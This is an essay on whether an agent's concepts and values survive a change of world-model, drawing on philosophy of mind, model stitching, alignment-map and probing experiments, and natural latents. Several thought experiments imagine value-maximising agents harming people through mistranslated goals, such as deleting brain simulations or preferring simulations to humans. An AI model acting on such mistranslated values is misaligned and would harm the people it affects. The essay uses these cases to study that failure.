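Aaronson's argument gives a designer something to measure, which Chalmers's unexplained "uniform mechanism" does not. But Aaronson's argument rests on a conjecture and assumes a reasonable way of writing down the inputs and outputs. As he notes, finding a number's prime factors is trivial if the number is already written as a list of them.

A mapping may also take little computation to use but much more to find. Cryptographers can run programs on data that remain encrypted throughout. Suppose a computer simulated a brain in this way. Anyone with the key could read off the brain's states with far less computation than simulating it again would take, so the computer would pass Aaronson's test. An agent without the key would see only numbers that look random. If it counted persons only where it could find an easily computed mapping, it would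 conclude that nobody was there and might switch the computer off.

### A machine with every reply written down

A nearest-match rule could pick whatever behaves most like a person, regardless of its internal organisation. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that such a rule would choose. Its programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation between two people in which at least one of them always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the questioner types again, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

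The machine can hold any conversation that Aunt Bertha could, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares this to someone who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The games may be brilliant, but they are no evidence that the person copying the moves can play. Block also argues that a robot could work like this, because its senses could distinguish only finitely many situations in a given time.

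Unlike the rock, Block's machine would have responded correctly to questions nobody asked. It therefore passes part of Chalmers's test, but it lacks the interacting parts of a person's brain. Anyone who agrees that it has no mind has to accept that whether a system has a mind depends partly on how it produces its behaviour.

Block anticipates the complaint that this is prejudice in favour of human beings. He imagines that we have traded with Martians for years and enjoyed their films, and then discover that their minds process information very differently from ours. He says that denying their intelligence would be "crude human chauvinism". His argument requires only that some ways of producing behaviour don't count as intelligent, which leaves room for many that do.

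Several philosophers reject the example or Block's explanation of it. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, goes further and holds that a being with a lookup table for a brain would have a mind. In Pelczar's version, a huge set of spreadsheets controls a human body, and each input determines the body's next movement and which spreadsheet to open next.

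David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson object that such a brain is static, because someone wrote all its possible responses in advance. Pelczar replies that what the body does on Tuesday still depends on what happened to it on Monday, because Monday's events determine which spreadsheet is open. Suppose a demon had written down every possible state of your brain before you were born and, at each moment, put your brain into the state determined by its previous state and your sensory input. Pelczar argues that you would still have a mind, so it can't matter that the responses existed in advance.

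The reply works against the complaint about writing things down in advance, but less well against Block, because the demon's notes describe a brain with billions of interacting parts, while the spreadsheets contain only the results. If the demon puts all the neurons into the right states, your brain still has its usual parts, but they no longer cause one another's activity. How much of your mind would be left depends on whether those causal links matter, which is the point in dispute.

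Block's machine would also be too large to build. If the questioner could choose from 10,000 sentences at each of 50 turns, it would need replies for 10²⁰⁰ conversations, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Aaronson discusses a common response to examples like this, that any program small enough to exist would need concepts and an ability to learn and reason to converse so well. On this view, a compact program has a mind even though a lookup table with exactly the same behaviour does not. Aaronson finds the idea extremely interesting but is reluctant to endorse it as a criterion for sentience.

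### Is a chatbot's conversation evidence that somebody is there?

The question became practical in June 2022, when Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, told the Washington Post that he believed the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. As Pelczar recounts, Lemoine said, "I know a person when I talk to it", and thought it didn't matter whether its brain was made of meat or code. Two days later, Block replied on Twitter that every system we are sure is sentient processes information mainly by turning electrical signals into chemical ones and back. Block thought it would be foolish to assume this didn't matter.

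The lookup table doesn't settle the dispute about chatbots, because no chatbot stores a reply to every possible conversation. A language model is far too small for that, so it has to compute its replies. That makes it a more interesting case than Block's machine, but it doesn't show that the computation resembles a person's.

Block's point about copied chess moves still partly applies to language models. They are trained on human writing that includes many descriptions of pain, grief and loneliness, so we should expect a good model to write convincingly about feelings whether or not it has any. People are also easily convinced. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words and turning the user's remarks into questions. The program was simple enough that a version fits into 200 lines of code, but Weizenbaum's secretary still asked him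 to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately.

A failure to converse is weak evidence that something lacks an inner life. Chalmers considers people who are blind, deaf and paralysed, who may have rich inner lives but can't show them. A rule that ranked candidates by how closely their conversation matched a human's would put a chatbot above such a person, and above every chimpanzee and newborn baby.

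Pelczar cites a 2025 book in which Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that existing language models are cognitive agents similar to us, though they don't say that the models are conscious. Pelczar thinks it is too early to judge whether existing models have beliefs and desires, but holds that anything that related inputs to outputs as a human brain does would have them, however it worked inside.

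Pelczar argues from evolution that natural selection shaped brains mainly for thinking, and could do so only through the behaviour they produced. The internal wiring mattered only because it affected how the brain's outputs depended on its inputs, so thinking must consist in that dependence. Pelczar acknowledges that an opponent can say thinking also involves how the brain does its job. The argument is also hard to use for translating a value, because people don't necessarily value what evolution selected for. Evolution favoured parents who protected their children, but parents care about the children themselves.

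Pelczar also treats consciousness separately from thought, since a being could perhaps have beliefs and intelligence without having any experiences. Someone who values persons for their experiences therefore needs more than the argument from evolution. Pelczar turns to a version of Chalmers's "dancing qualia" thought experiment. In the original, surgeons install a silicon copy of part of your brain next to the original part, with a switch between them. If silicon produced different experiences, flipping the switch back and forth would change your experiences dramatically. But because the two circuits do the same job, you would say and believe that nothing had happened. Chalmers finds it implausible that anyone could fail to notice such a change, and concludes that the experiences would be the same.

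### What each view counts as an error

Pelczar arranges the main views in order of how much they demand. Lemoine is at one end, since he thinks that the right behaviour is enough. Pelczar's own view is close to this. Mainstream functionalists, whom Pelczar regards as the majority, also require the right internal organisation. Pelczar places Block at the far end, among those who think that only a biological organism can have a mind like ours. (Block's tweet by itself is more cautious, since it says only that the chemistry is probably important.)

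| Candidate | If the right responses are enough | If organisation also matters | If only biology will do |
|---|---|---|---|
| a living human | person | person | person |
| a complete simulation of a brain, controlling a robot | person | person | stand-in |
| a lookup table controlling a robot | person | stand-in | stand-in |
| a rock under Putnam's mapping | stand-in | stand-in | stand-in |

Suppose an agent that values persons learns that it can run 100 simulated brains for the cost of supporting one human. The simulations would talk about their hopes and childhoods whether or not they were people. If functionalists are right, they are people, and an agent that deleted them to save electricity would be killing them. If only biological beings can be people, an agent that replaced the human population with simulations would leave nobody alive.

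Uncertainty can make this worse, as it did for the agent that settled for moissanite. If an agent maximises the expected number of persons and gives each simulation only a 10% chance of being a person, it will count 100 simulations as 10 persons and choose them over one human, even though it thinks the simulations probably aren't people.

Supporters of the biological view often say that simulating something doesn't produce it. A simulated storm, for example, doesn't make anything wet. Searle also uses the weather example, granting that a computer can simulate a brain just as it can simulate a weather system. Functionalists can answer that some things do survive simulation, since a simulated calculator really does add. The question is then whether a mind is more like a storm or more like addition. Block's observation about brain chemistry doesn't settle this, because the creatures we are sure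 are sentient have many other things in common, such as having evolved on Earth. Someone has to decide which shared features matter, as Goodman argued about similarity in general.

Pelczar attributes to Rosa Cao the milder position that organisation is what counts, but that only biological material can produce the organisation a mind requires. If that is right, the complete simulation in the table can't be built, and an agent should suspect that anything offered as one has left something out. This is partly a question for engineers and neuroscientists, unlike the dispute about storms and sums.

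Functionalists also face a problem with counting. Shagrir argues that existing theories of implementation, including Chalmers's, allow a single physical system to implement several complex automata at once. If implementing the right automaton is enough for a mind, one such system might have several minds. Chalmers accepts that one piece of matter can support more than one mind, as when a computer runs two AI programs. Shagrir has argued elsewhere that such cases count against the view that the right computation is enough for a mind. An agent that valued the number of persons would have a reason to look for hardware that could be described in as many ways as possible, even though doing so might add very little to the world besides new descriptions.

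Better measurements would help with some of these cases. They could show whether a robot contained a lookup table or a working copy of a brain. But a functionalist and someone who thinks a person must be biological could agree on every measurement of that copy and still disagree about whether it was a person. Using a search that compares only structure means assuming from the start that the functionalist is right, because the search ignores what the parts are made of.

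## What do tests of automatic matching in neural networks show?

Researchers have also tried automatic matching on trained neural networks, where nobody wrote the concepts down and a program has to find them among thousands of numbers. These experiments match concepts within one network or between two. None translates an agent's goal, so they provide only indirect evidence about translating values. But in several, the experimenters knew in advance what each network had learned, so they could check whether a high-scoring match paired concepts that belonged together.

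A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers, called activations, into the next, and the last layer gives the answer. The activations at a given layer are the network's representation of the input.

### Joining half of one network to half of another

Researchers can compare two networks by cutting both at the same layer and attaching the front of the first to the back of the second. The two parts encode information differently, so researchers insert a small layer between them, called a stitch, and train only that. If the joined network does at least as well as the second network did alone, researchers have usually concluded that the two represent similar information. *Model Stitching* (2023) presents this as more informative than comparing the geometry of the activations, because it measures whether one network can use what the other has computed. Its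 results were puzzling, though, because fronts cut at a late layer also worked when attached to backs cut at a much earlier one.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested the usual conclusion on networks that had learned different things by design. One network learned to name handwritten digits on backgrounds whose colour varied at random. Another learned to name colours from plain patches with no digits. They then trained stitches on pictures in which every digit always had its own background colour. At all five places where they cut the networks, joining the colour network's front to the digit network's back produced a network that scored higher than the digit network alone.

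The experimenters also removed the digits from the test, to rule out the possibility that the colour network had let through information about shapes without using it. The back half now came from a network that had learned grey digits and got 99.0% of them right. The joined network was given only patches of colour and had to give the digit assigned to each colour. It scored 100% at every cut. The stitch had learned to present red to the back half as a 0, green as a 1, and so on.

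The experimenters then replaced the front half with random numbers. They picked ten random points in the space of activations, one for each class, and made 6,000 noisy copies of each. The stitch connected these to the digit network without difficulty. (This noise only simulated a front half's output, since no network had produced it.)

Larger networks gave similar results. The table gives the percentage of correct first answers for three pairings, from the earliest cut to the latest. The image network had learned to recognise objects in photographs, and the birdsong network identified ten kinds of bird from pictures of the sound frequencies in their songs. The stylised network had learned to recognise the same objects, but from photographs with altered textures, which forced it to rely on shape.

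| Cut | Image front, birdsong back | Noise, image back | Stylised front, image back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (earliest) | 15.4 | 4.8 | 10.6 |
| 2 | 19.0 | 4.1 | 11.2 |
| 3 | 25.0 | 96.6 | 17.6 |
| 4 | 46.2 | 100 | 30.3 |
| 5 | 75.6 | 100 | 45.5 |
| 6 (latest) | 88.4 | 100 | 49.2 |
| Back half's own network, on its own task | 78.0 | 76.1 | 76.1 |

Of the three front ends, only the stylised network had learned the same subject as the back half, yet it was the only one to fail at every cut. Random noise passed at four of the six. The score seems to have depended mainly on how neatly the front half separated its classes. The stylised network separated them poorly and got only 56% of its own pictures right, while the noise came in tidy clusters. Smith and colleagues favour this explanation, and when they spread the noise clusters further in the digit experiment, the stitch's accuracy fell.

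Geometry helps explain why tidy clusters are enough. Apart from some rescaling, a stitch multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant. In a space of nine or more dimensions, such a map can send ten randomly placed points to any ten targets, and these networks have hundreds of dimensions at the last cut.

The same freedom allows a stitch to swap concepts within a single network. Smith and colleagues cut a network that recognises digits, rejoined it with a stitch, and trained the stitch on labels shifted one place round, so that a picture of a 7 counted as an 8. The rejoined network gave the shifted answers as accurately as the original had given the correct ones, especially at the later cuts. Other shifts also worked. This resembles the swapped map for diamond and glass, except that here the experimenters chose the swap. Both halves still worked as well as before, and nobody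 could have told from the score that every digit now had the wrong name.

A poor score is also hard to interpret, because a good stitch may exist that training didn't find. Smith and colleagues ran most of the larger experiments only once and didn't tune the training. They also found that joining a network to itself could raise its accuracy, which suggests that the stitch learns to do part of the task as well as translate. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proposes measuring this unwanted learning by stitching from a network with random weights. It also proves a limit on the error after stitching, based on a measure of how similarly the two representations compare pairs of inputs. This gives good reason to expect similar representations to join well, but the experiments with colour and noise show that representations can join well without being similar.

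### Checking what each network ignores

One response is to make the test harder to pass. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) argues that the ordinary test doesn't detect which differences between inputs each network ignores. For example, a network that relies on colour treats two red pictures alike even if they contain different shapes, while one that relies on shape does not.

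The experimenters start with an image of random noise and change it in 200 small steps until the front half represents it almost exactly as it represents a real picture. The result may not look like anything to a person. They make one such image for every training picture, train the stitch to reproduce the back half's own response to these images, and then test the joined network on ordinary pictures. The generated images are as good for training as real ones if both networks ignore the same differences. Otherwise, the back half responds to each generated image as if it were something different from the real picture, and the stitch learns nothing useful.

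In the main test, the front half came from a network trained on pictures with added coloured pixels that gave away the answer. Without those pixels, it did little better than chance. The back half came from a network trained on the same pictures without the added pixels. Ordinary stitching rated the two networks as highly similar in the deeper layers, but under the new test their similarity soon fell to chance. Two networks that differed only in their random starting weights did much better.

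The new test also reduced another kind of cheating. When the experimenters added pixel clues that neither network had encountered before, ordinary stitches learned to use them, but the new ones mostly did not. The new test also gave a different result for networks trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to a picture. Ordinary stitching had rated them as similar to networks without this training, but the new test found them more similar to one another than to those networks.

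Athanasiadis and colleagues studied only image classifiers, and they acknowledge that nobody has an independent measure of how similar two networks are. They judged the test by whether it gave the expected answers in cases like the cheating network. One version of the test couldn't recover the obvious match when they joined a large network to itself. The method requires the stitch to copy the back half's responses. When they used human labels as the target instead, the odd images made little difference.

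A diamond agent could similarly search for stones that its old model can't distinguish from diamond and check whether its new model separates them. The search might well turn up moissanite, but someone would still have to say which of the two stones the agent should collect.

### A map flexible enough to fit anything

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside networks, often want to know whether a network follows a particular procedure. Their approach is closer than stitching is to the causal tests that Chalmers proposed for rocks and brains.

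A language model that reads "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave the bag to" should continue with "Anna". A simple procedure for this has one intermediate step, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and then answers with the other person. To find out whether the model follows this procedure, researchers look for an alignment map, an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into a new list of numbers, some of which are supposed to hold the intermediate step.

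They test the map by transplanting those numbers. They run the model on the sentence about Anna and Ben, and on another in which the first person named is the giver. They copy the numbers for the intermediate step from the second run into the first, convert the result back into ordinary activations, and let the model finish. According to the procedure, the answer should change from "Anna" to "Ben". Intervention accuracy is the share of transplants that have the predicted effect. Guessing between the two names would give about 50%.

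Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test can't fail if the alignment map may be any invertible function. For any algorithm and any network, a map exists that gives perfect intervention accuracy, on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them, as one could list all finite texts.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always give different activations.
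- At every layer, some activations would lead to each possible answer, with no ties.
- The network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into it in the right order, with at least one number to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof relies on there being far more real numbers than texts. Every input can therefore have its own code, and the alignment map can write that code into each number of the new list. Any one of these numbers then identifies the whole input, which is enough to look up the value of any step in the algorithm.

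A transplant produces a mixture that no input would produce, such as the code for sentence 42 in the place for the intermediate step and the code for sentence 17 everywhere else. The algorithm determines what the answer to this mixture should be. By the third assumption, infinitely many activations lead to that answer, and nearly all of them are unused. The map converts the mixture into one of these activations. Doing this for every possible mixture makes the test succeed every time.

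The map in the proof is effectively a huge lookup table that determines the answer, and the network only outputs it. Putnam's labels for the rock worked in much the same way, but they described only a single run. The alignment map also gives the right results for interventions, which were supposed to rule out such tricks.

Some of the assumptions are only approximately true. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer, the usual kind of language model, almost certainly loses no information when its weights are random, but the proof ignores rounding in real computers. Some networks also can't produce every possible answer. The theorem proves only that a map exists, and nobody could write down one as large as the proof requires, so the experiments were needed to test whether training could produce such maps.

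### How much training can find

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map, which they call identity, linear and non-linear. Identity maps used the activations unchanged, linear maps could only rotate or reflect them, and non-linear maps were neural networks built to be reversible. The researchers trained each map on the transplants and then measured its accuracy on transplants it had not seen.

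The experiments on the task with two names used four sizes of Pythia, a family of public language models, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest sizes learned the task. But the non-linear maps reached 100% intervention accuracy at all four sizes before training, when the models still had random weights. A model with random weights can't follow a procedure for finding the right name, but it passes on enough information about the sentence for a trained map to find the name itself.

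This result goes beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve their task. The maps also worked on sentences outside their training data, so the result isn't simple memorisation. But those sentences drew on the same set of names as the training sentences. When the experimenters tested the maps with different names, the map for the 410-million-parameter model with random weights failed, while the non-linear map for the trained model still worked perfectly and the linear one worked fairly well.

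Training also made simpler maps sufficient. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. A non-linear map with eight layers scored nearly 100% from the random initial weights to the end of training, so its score did not show when the model learned. Maps with one or two layers reached 100% only as training went on. A linear map came close to 100% only at the end, and its score rose roughly in step with the model's performance.

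The pattern has exceptions. Full training lowered the score for the two smallest models. The experimenters repeated the test with five other sets of starting weights. One model never learned the task, and they found no good map for another, perhaps because they had trained the map badly.

In a second task, a small network was given two pairs of items and had to classify whether the pairs were alike, meaning that both matched or neither did. With linear maps, the intermediate results, such as whether the first pair matched, seemed easy to find in the early layers and hard to find in the third. This difference disappeared with non-linear maps. The most complex maps scored over 80% even when the network had random weights.

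But no map could align the network with an algorithm whose only intermediate step was to copy the first item. Every map scored near 50%, which is chance for a yes-or-no answer. When the experimenters cut the training set from 1.28 million transplants to 1,000, the non-linear map got over 99% of those 1,000 right. They concluded that the map was probably too small to store the full answer sheet that the theorem describes.

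### Should the theorem worry anyone?

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They even grant that, in a minimal sense, a network implements any algorithm for which such a map exists, because the map lets someone control the network in the way the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every such match explains something.

Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who can tell whether two shapes match and whether two faces match, and can then say whether the two answers agree. If the child really makes two comparisons and compares the results, we should expect the same success when arrows replace the faces. An explanation that covers only the tests already done gives no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues therefore want a good explanation to predict what the system will do with new material, and they expect it to do so when the map picks out parts that the system itself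 uses.

The test with new names supports them. By their standard, the match with the trained model passes and the match with the untrained one fails, although both had scored 100% before. Their reply is weaker where it says that Sutter and colleagues found the maps strikingly difficult to learn. That describes the algorithm that copied the first item, but for the untrained language models, training found perfect maps.

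One could also insist on linear maps. Sutter and colleagues say this is reasonable if there are grounds to think that a network stores the relevant concept linearly, but they can offer no general justification. Some networks apparently store concepts in other ways. Researchers have found, for instance, language models that represent the days of the week around a circle and small networks that store sequences in a thoroughly non-linear form. Geiger and colleagues reply that they know of no large pretrained language model in which a non-linear representation plays the role of a step in an algorithm. But most researchers have been looking with linear tools, so the lack of known examples is weak support for requiring linear maps.

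### Looking for knowledge by its consistency

The stitches and alignment maps were learned from examples with known answers. An older line of work tried to do without such examples. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for what a model treats as true using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

For each yes-or-no question, they gave the model two versions, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no", and recorded the activations. They then trained a probe, a small function that turns the activations into a probability that the statement is true. If p is the probability for the "yes" version and q for the "no" version, training minimises

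(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)².

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes a probe that gives ½ for everything. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, while one that gives ½ and ½ has a loss of 0.25. The probe is trained without labels for which answers are correct.

Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was on average about four percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly. It also remained accurate when the prompts encouraged a model to answer wrongly. These results suggested that a researcher might find a concept such as truth inside a network using only the concept's logical role, much as de Blanc's search is meant to find diamond from its role in the old model.

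But many things other than truth have the same role. If a probe fits perfectly, swapping "true" and "false" throughout gives another probe that fits perfectly, so the method needs outside information to tell the two apart. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved more generally that a probe can fit perfectly by tracking any property that a question either has or lacks, such as mentioning a banana. If p is 1 and q is 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't, the loss is exactly zero. With 1,000 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign such a property, and all of them fit as well as the truth does.

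This proof, like the theorem on alignment maps, allows the probe to be any function. In practice, the method uses a simple linear probe, which can't pick out most of those properties. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested the method by adding one of two irrelevant words, "banana" or "shed", to questions about whether film reviews were positive. The probes tended to sort the questions by the added word instead of by whether the review was positive. In another experiment, the text included the opinion of a character called Alice, and probes often learned to predict her opinion.

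The results show that restricting a probe to simple functions doesn't protect it from picking the wrong feature when that feature is also simple and is more prominent than the right one. They don't show how often a probe would go wrong on ordinary text, because the experimenters planted these distractions. The same problem could easily arise when matching an agent's old concept to a new one, since "diamond" and "what the programmers call diamond" would behave alike in most of the agent's records.

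The wider dispute about probes was still open in 2025. Sutter and colleagues list several proposed ways to stop a probe from learning the answer by itself, including consistency, limits on memorisation and penalties for complexity. They think research on probes never settled which was right, and that the same trade-off between a map's accuracy and its complexity now arises again in the study of alignment maps.

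### Translating without a dictionary

The most encouraging evidence comes from embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Two models usually give the same text completely different vectors. Learning to translate between the two models' vectors is straightforward with enough texts that both have processed. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that this is often possible without any shared texts.

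Their method, called vec2vec, starts with a set of vectors from each model, made from different texts. It trains a translator in each direction, through a shared intermediate space. It also trains a second network to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, and trains the translators to make that network fail. A vector translated to the other space and back should end up where it started, and vectors that were close together should stay close together. De Blanc's search also used translation there and back, and Gromov-Wasserstein matching is also designed to preserve distances.

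The experimenters tested the method by translating one model's vectors into the other's and comparing the results with the vectors the other model had actually produced for the same texts. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, reached 0.92 for the best pairs of models. In the best cases, the method also matched more than 8,000 shuffled vectors to their counterparts without error, which a rule that mixed up the meanings of texts could not have done.

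The results were clearly worse for CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, than for pairs of models trained only on text. Some runs also fail, because training two networks against each other is unreliable. Guy Dar's *mini-vec2vec* (2025) describes the original method as effective but unstable and demanding a lot of computation. It replaces the translators with a single linear map, and reports matches that are as good or better with a small fraction of the computation.

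Colour could pass for digits because the stitch had to place only ten classes, and any arrangement of them would do. Matching texts succeeds because thousands of texts have a far more detailed pattern of similarities. If texts about tax law form a large, dense cluster and texts about cheese a small one, a map that swaps them will put vectors in the wrong places and change the distances to everything else. There are probably few ways to rearrange such a pattern that leave it almost unchanged, so a search that finds a good fit has usually found the right one.

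A popular and more ambitious explanation is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed by Huh and others in 2024, that different models converge on a shared statistical picture of reality as they improve. Smith and colleagues object to using successful joins as evidence for this, since joins can also succeed with random noise, which contains no picture of reality. The objection applies less to vec2vec, which learned to translate without being told which vectors correspond. But the text models had learned from similar kinds of writing, so their agreement may reflect how people write at least as much as how the world is.

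### When the matches were reliable

Another experiment by Sutter and colleagues is especially useful because they knew the right answer. They used a task with three yes-or-no facts, a, b and c. One procedure for solving it computes "a and b" and "b and c", then checks whether either is true. Another checks whether b is true and at least one of a and c is true. The two procedures always give the same final answer but use different intermediate steps.

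The experimenters trained one network to store the steps of the first procedure in its second layer. In that layer, the first procedure scored perfectly with linear maps, and the second scored about 75%. They trained another network on the second procedure, which then scored perfectly with linear maps, while the first scored about 65%. With non-linear maps, both procedures scored almost perfectly in both networks. The score therefore showed which procedure a network had learned only when the experimenters limited the map's flexibility.

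The linear maps had an advantage because the experimenters had put the steps where they were easy to recover with such maps. A network that stored the right steps in a more complex way might have scored low. So a simple map that fits is better evidence than a complex one, but the lack of a simple map doesn't show that a concept is missing.

Simplicity alone was not enough in the stitching experiments, where the stitches were also linear. The stitches had to arrange only ten classes, and the experimenters had specified where each should go. The matches that held up had to account for much more than the experimenters had specified. Translated vectors had to fit the relations among thousands of texts, and the alignment map for the trained language model had to work with names absent from its training data. In another example mentioned by Geiger and colleagues, linear maps to the steps of an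 algorithm helped predict how a language model would handle variants of its task. A model that can judge whether a price in Canadian dollars lies between two limits should also be able to do so for a price in Turkish lira, if it uses the same steps for both.

A diamond agent could take some of these precautions by preferring simple mappings, fitting them to as much of both models as possible, and testing them on experience it had held back. That would rule out many accidental matches, but it would not have ruled out the digit network that called every 7 an 8, which was just as accurate on new pictures as on old ones. The experimenters knew its answers were wrong because they knew what a 7 looks like.

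## When is a concept guaranteed to survive translation?

A simple mapping that works on new data is probably a good one, but it isn't guaranteed to be. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give a condition that an agent can check in its own model and that guarantees its concept has a counterpart in any other model of a broad class, including models nobody has thought of yet. They also prove that no weaker condition gives this guarantee for that class. They present the result as a first step toward a mathematical treatment of the indeterminacy that Quine described.

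### Two agents and a container of gas

The theorem is about two agents, Alice and Bob, who model the same environment. Each model has two observables, X₁ and X₂, and a latent variable Λ that explains how the observables are related. Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂, but their latents can be completely different. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice explains a list of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob models them with a big neural network. In an ontological crisis, Alice would be the agent with its old model and Bob the same agent with its new one.

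A latent can meet two conditions:

- **Mediation:** the observables are independent given the latent. Someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁.
- **Redundancy:** each observable alone determines the latent. There are functions f₁ and f₂ such that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it meets both conditions. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. X₁ is the exact state of the molecules in one chunk of the gas, and X₂ is the exact state of a chunk some distance away. The speeds of the molecules in either chunk determine the temperature almost exactly, so temperature is redundant. Temperature also mediates. Once it is known, one chunk's state gives almost no further information about the other's, because collisions scramble everything else.

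"Observable" here means any variable that both agents make predictions about, even one that nobody could measure, such as the state of every molecule.

### Why a mediator determines a redundant latent

Suppose that Bob's latent mediates and Alice's, the temperature, is redundant. For simplicity, let the gas be either hot or cold. Suppose also that a value b of Bob's latent leaves the temperature uncertain, with probability p that the gas is hot. Given b, the first chunk is in a hot state with probability p and the second is in a cold state with probability 1 − p. Because b makes the chunks independent, the probability of both is p(1 − p).

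But redundancy means the two chunks always give the same temperature, so p(1 − p) must be 0, and p must be 0 or 1. So each value of Bob's latent goes with exactly one temperature, even if Bob's model has no variable for temperature.

The argument also shows how to build φ, the mapping from new states to old ones. For each state of Bob's model, we use the model to generate a possible X₁ and apply Alice's function f₁ to it. Every X₁ possible in that state gives the same answer. This procedure can't produce a swapped map like the one for the diamond-or-glass box. That swap was possible because both materials gave the same reading, but different values of a redundant latent never give the same reading.

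The proof used Bob's mediation and Alice's redundancy, but not Alice's mediation. A reader pointed out in the discussion of the LessWrong version of *Natural Latents* that the theorem has to assume Alice's latent mediates, because otherwise it would allow constants. A "latent" that always equals 7, for example, is redundant and translates perfectly, but it carries no information. A latent that mediates must account for everything the two observables have in common. If both agents' latents are natural, each determines the other, so they are the same variable with different labels.

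### Why nothing weaker is enough

Suppose Alice's latent is a mediator, and she wants to be sure that it will be a function of Bob's latent whichever mediator Bob uses. Bob could use X₁ itself, which counts as a mediator because anyone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁ again. Alice's latent therefore has to be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent has to be a function of X₂ too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

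A model that explains a gas by listing every molecule in one corner of it would be strange. If Alice could assume that Bob's model was sensible, a weaker condition might be enough to give her a guarantee, but someone would first have to define "sensible". The theorem doesn't need that definition because it covers every mediator.

### A coin and its median

In practice an observable rarely determines anything exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. It measures errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. Let ε_med be the Kullback-Leibler divergence that measures how far the observables are from being independent given Bob's latent. Let ε_red be the most uncertainty about Alice's latent that can remain after seeing one observable. Then Bob's latent determines Alice's to within

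ε_med + 2ε_red.

In the worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and notes the median, which here is whichever side came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. She knows nothing about the coin's bias, so she treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Given the bias, the flips are independent, so the bias mediates exactly and ε_med is 0.

The second batch nearly always has the same median as the first. After seeing only the second batch, Carol has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. The average is small because 1,000 flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so only coins that close to fair, about 6% of them, leave her with much uncertainty, roughly one bit. By the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. A more careful count lowers this bound to 0.058 bits, because the first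 batch determines its own median exactly. The same bounds hold for anything Bob uses in place of the bias, provided it makes the two batches independent.

(The median is not itself a natural latent. Coins that land heads 55% and 95% of the time both have a median of heads, so the exact count in one batch still helps to predict the other. But the median is redundant, which is enough for it to survive translation.)

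The error is small on average because nearly fair coins are rare. But an agent that valued a median of heads and could choose its coins might have reason to choose nearly fair ones, perhaps because they were cheaper. Its uncertainty would then be close to one bit. The bound holds for the distribution that Alice and Bob agreed on, and an agent's actions can change that distribution.

### How common are natural latents?

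An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity can be determined with certainty from each observable and the observables are independent given that quantity. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, a LessWrong post from June 2026, shows that a little noise can rule this out. If X₁ and X₂ are copies of the same random bit, that bit is a natural latent. If a fresh random bit replaces the second copy 1% of the time, the two still share 0.955 bits of information, but every combination of values becomes possible. The only exactly redundant latent, meaning one that can be determined with certainty from either bit alone, is then a constant.

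Approximate natural latents are more common but also limited. A July 2026 follow-up, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, calculates the limits for pairs of measurements that follow a joint bell curve. When the two measurements agree almost perfectly, any latent that fully explains their agreement contains about half a bit of information that neither measurement reveals alone. Allowing some error in both conditions reduces the larger of the two errors, but not below about a fifth of a bit.

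The half bit also appears in the bias of a die, which Wentworth and Lorell list among their intuitive examples of natural latents. If Alice and Bob see separate, equally long runs of rolls, adding Bob's run to Alice's halves the variance of her estimate, which is worth half a bit however long the runs are. The longer the runs, the finer the digits this information affects. After a million rolls each, Alice's and Bob's estimates would differ only around the fourth decimal place. That difference doesn't matter to someone who wants a roughly fair die, though a utility function that jumped at exactly one sixth could depend on it.

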